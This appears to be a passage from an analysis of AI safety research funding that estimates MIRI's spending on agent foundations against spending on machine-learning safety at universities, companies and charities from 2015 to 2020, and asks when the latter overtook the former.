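In December 2019 MIRI expected to have 20 research staff by February, after adding nine in a little over two years, which implies it had 11 at the end of 2017. Two of the 11 were software engineers hired that year. Soares traces the new programme to his own ideas and those of Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. If these five worked only on the new programme and everyone hired afterwards joined it, six researchers would have remained on agent foundations throughout. They would have made up 55% of the team at the end of 2017, half of the average team in 2018, 38% in 2019 and 30% in 2020.

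The second assumption is harsh but not absurd. In 2018 MIRI was still recruiting for agent foundations, though "at a much slower pace" than it was recruiting engineers. Some later recruits certainly worked on something else. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, studied the safety of systems trained by machine learning, so about a twentieth of MIRI's 2020 budget, under $0.4 million, arguably belongs in the machine-learning column. The estimates below leave it out.

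| Year | High estimate, $m | Low estimate, $m | Basis of the low estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2016 | 1.8 | 1.2 | One third spent on the machine-learning agenda |
| 2017 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 6 of 11 researchers |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6 of 12 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 6 of 16 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 6 of 20 |

The gap between the two estimates grows from $0.6 million to $5.4 million, and by 2020 it is larger than everything the known university groups spent on machine-learning safety.

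### The crossover in Farquhar's table

If each organisation is given one label, Farquhar's figures show that spending on machine-learning safety, together with any other technical work at universities, passed spending on agent foundations in 2016. Universities and companies together spent $0.70 million on technical work in 2015, against $1.65 million at non-profits. In 2016 they spent $2.82 million against $1.84 million, and the forecast for 2017 was $3.58 million against $2.08 million.

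Machine-learning safety overtakes agent foundations in these figures only if company spending is included. Universities spent $1.22 million in 2016, a third less than the non-profits, and were forecast to spend $1.48 million in 2017, compared with $2.08 million for the non-profits.

Company spending is also the figure most likely to be wrong, because Farquhar seems to have counted a full year's cost for researchers who arrived at the end of 2016. Halving Farquhar's figure leaves machine-learning safety with $2.02 million and agent foundations with $1.84 million, a lead of $0.18 million. That lead disappears if companies spent less than $0.62 million, which would fund about two full-time researchers for the year at $300,000 each. The main series uses $1.0 million for company spending, and the lowest plausible estimate is $0.7 million, so 2016 is still the year machine-learning safety overtook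 agent foundations, though by a small margin.

High salaries account for little of the companies' lead in 2016. MIRI spent $1.76 million that year and had seven research fellows at the end of it. That is about $250,000 per fellow, not far below what Farquhar assumed a company researcher cost. At MIRI's rate, the main series would still put universities and companies at about $2.1 million.

Uncertainty about what universities were studying is a bigger problem. Their $1.22 million came almost entirely from FLI, and some of FLI's grants, such as the one for crowdsourcing research, were only loosely about learning systems. If 15% of the university money went to such work, that would erase the lead machine-learning safety still has after company spending is halved. With the main series' company figure and MIRI's actual expenses, 38% of the university money would have to be misclassified to erase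 the lead.

Reclassifying some of MIRI's work has the opposite effect, and a large one, because each dollar is subtracted from one field and added to the other. Even without company spending, machine-learning safety leads in 2016 if MIRI spent more than about $0.27 million, or 15% of its budget, on its machine-learning agenda. If MIRI spent a third, as the May announcement implies, machine-learning safety received $1.8 million and agent foundations $1.2 million. Machine-learning safety may therefore have overtaken agent foundations in charitable funding because of a shift within MIRI, which Farquhar's non-profit row does not show.

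The 2017 forecast is also incomplete, because Farquhar left out a new centre under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The centre probably received Open Philanthropy's grant to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. That grant works out at $0.6 million a year, and adding it brings the universities' total to $2.08 million, the same as the non-profits'.

### Extending the comparison to 2020

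The next table extends the comparison to the end of the decade and counts spending in three ways. The first counts all spending, including the central estimate of what companies spent on safety researchers. The second counts only charitable money, and the third also excludes the OpenAI grant. University money consists of FLI's technical grants, CHAI's spending and the Montreal grant. All figures are in millions of dollars.

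| Year | Agent foundations, low to high | Machine learning, all spending | Machine learning, charitable | Machine learning, charitable without OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2016 | 1.2–1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2017 | 1.2–2.1 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 2018 | 1.8–3.7 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| 2019 | 2.3–6.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.3–7.7 | 17.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

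With the low estimate for 2016, each machine-learning column for that year should also include the $0.6 million that MIRI spent on its own machine-learning agenda.

From 2017 to 2019, the charitable column for machine learning exceeds the all-spending column, even though total spending should include charitable money. The charitable column counts the whole $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, while the all-spending column counts only the estimated cost of safety researchers. Open Philanthropy later guessed that only $1 million to $6.5 million a year of the grant supported anything other than governance.

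The dates that follow are these.

| Rule | Low estimate of agent foundations | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | 2016 | 2016 |
| Charitable money | 2016 or 2017 | Ahead from 2017 to 2019 only |
| Charitable money without OpenAI | 2016 or 2017 | Ahead in 2017 only |

A crossover has to last, so neither entry about charitable money in the right-hand column counts as one.

### MIRI and CHAI in 2019

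In 2019 MIRI spent $6.05 million, about three times the $2.0 million that CHAI spent. A donor who knew of only these two organizations might reasonably have thought that agent foundations, MIRI's approach, still dominated.

But CHAI accounted for only part of charitable spending on machine-learning safety. Adding about $0.7 million for the year from FLI's second round of grants and $0.6 million from the Montreal grant lowers the ratio to 1.8. The table leaves out the non-profit Ought, which spent another $1.2 million, because its experiments used people more than trained systems. But Ought's purpose was to find methods for supervising machine learning, and including it lowers the ratio to 1.3.

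After that, $1.5 million a year from the OpenAI grant is enough to put machine-learning safety ahead. The lowest estimate of the grant's non-governance funding, $1 million, would fall just short.

All of this assumes that MIRI spent its whole budget on agent foundations. The low estimate for its spending on that work in 2019 is $2.3 million, only slightly more than CHAI's entire budget.

### How firm the dates are

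Counting all spending, machine-learning safety most likely overtook agent foundations in 2016, and 2017 is the latest plausible year. The strongest case against 2016 assumes that companies spent $0.7 million and that a quarter of the university money went to subjects other than learning systems. Each assumption is reasonable alone, and together they would put machine-learning safety at $1.6 million, less than MIRI's whole budget. By 2017 the lead is too large for the same adjustments to reverse it.

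The lead is slightly less certain to have lasted than the central figures suggest. With the lowest estimate of company spending and the highest estimate for agent foundations, machine-learning safety is ahead by only $0.6 million in 2019 and behind by about $0.3 million in 2020. This combination is fairly unlikely, and including Ought would put machine-learning safety ahead in 2020, but the lead depends on the number of company researchers, which nobody has published.

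For charitable funding, the date depends more on how agent foundations is defined than on missing data. Under the strict definition, machine-learning safety was ahead by 2017 at the latest. Without the OpenAI grant, its lead had narrowed to about $0.6 million by 2020, because CHAI spent less during the pandemic and the two FLI rounds were smaller or nearly finished. With Ought left out, the lead would disappear if eight of MIRI's researchers, rather than six, had worked on agent foundations that year.

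On the broad reading, MIRI outgrew the charities and university groups on the machine-learning side. The university figures omit some of Open Philanthropy's machine-learning grants, which weakens this result. The 2018 gap is so small that Ought's $0.5 million would nearly close it. Closing the 2020 gap would take another $4.8 million, or $3.6 million with Ought included. That seems a lot to be missing from a year in which CHAI spent $1.65 million, but a complete copy of the grants database could settle the question.

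The OpenAI grant is a questionable basis for dating the shift. Counting it puts machine learning six times ahead of MIRI in 2017, but the grant drops out of the calculation in 2020, when OpenAI was presumably doing more safety research. The rule that excludes OpenAI is more informative about how donors divided their money between the two kinds of research. Total spending is the right measure of which kind had more resources, because researchers at DeepMind worked on safety without charitable funding.

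### Growth in one field and decline in the other

For the years to 2020, there is good evidence that machine-learning safety grew, but not that agent foundations shrank. People often infer that decline from the fact that machine-learning safety overtook agent foundations, but it needs separate evidence. Under the all-spending rule, money for machine-learning safety rose from $0.7 million in 2015 to about $17 million in 2020, most of it at companies.

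Agent foundations' share of the money going to the two fields fell from 70% in 2015 to between 12% and 31% in 2020. Its funding in dollars still grew between 2016 and 2020, about twofold on the low estimate and more than fourfold on the high one.

The low estimate assumes that the same six researchers worked on agent foundations from the end of 2017, so it doubles only because MIRI's spending per researcher rose from about $190,000 in 2017 to $390,000 in 2020. Some of that increase paid for recruiting, highly paid engineers and moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, which did not necessarily make agent foundations research itself more expensive. If each of the six had still cost what a researcher did in 2017, spending on agent foundations would have stayed flat at about $1.2 million a year.

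Flat funding for agent foundations could still have felt like decline to the people working on it, because the wider field was growing so fast and MIRI's new money and most of its new recruits were going to another programme. But the accounts to 2020 do not show that donors abandoned the subject.
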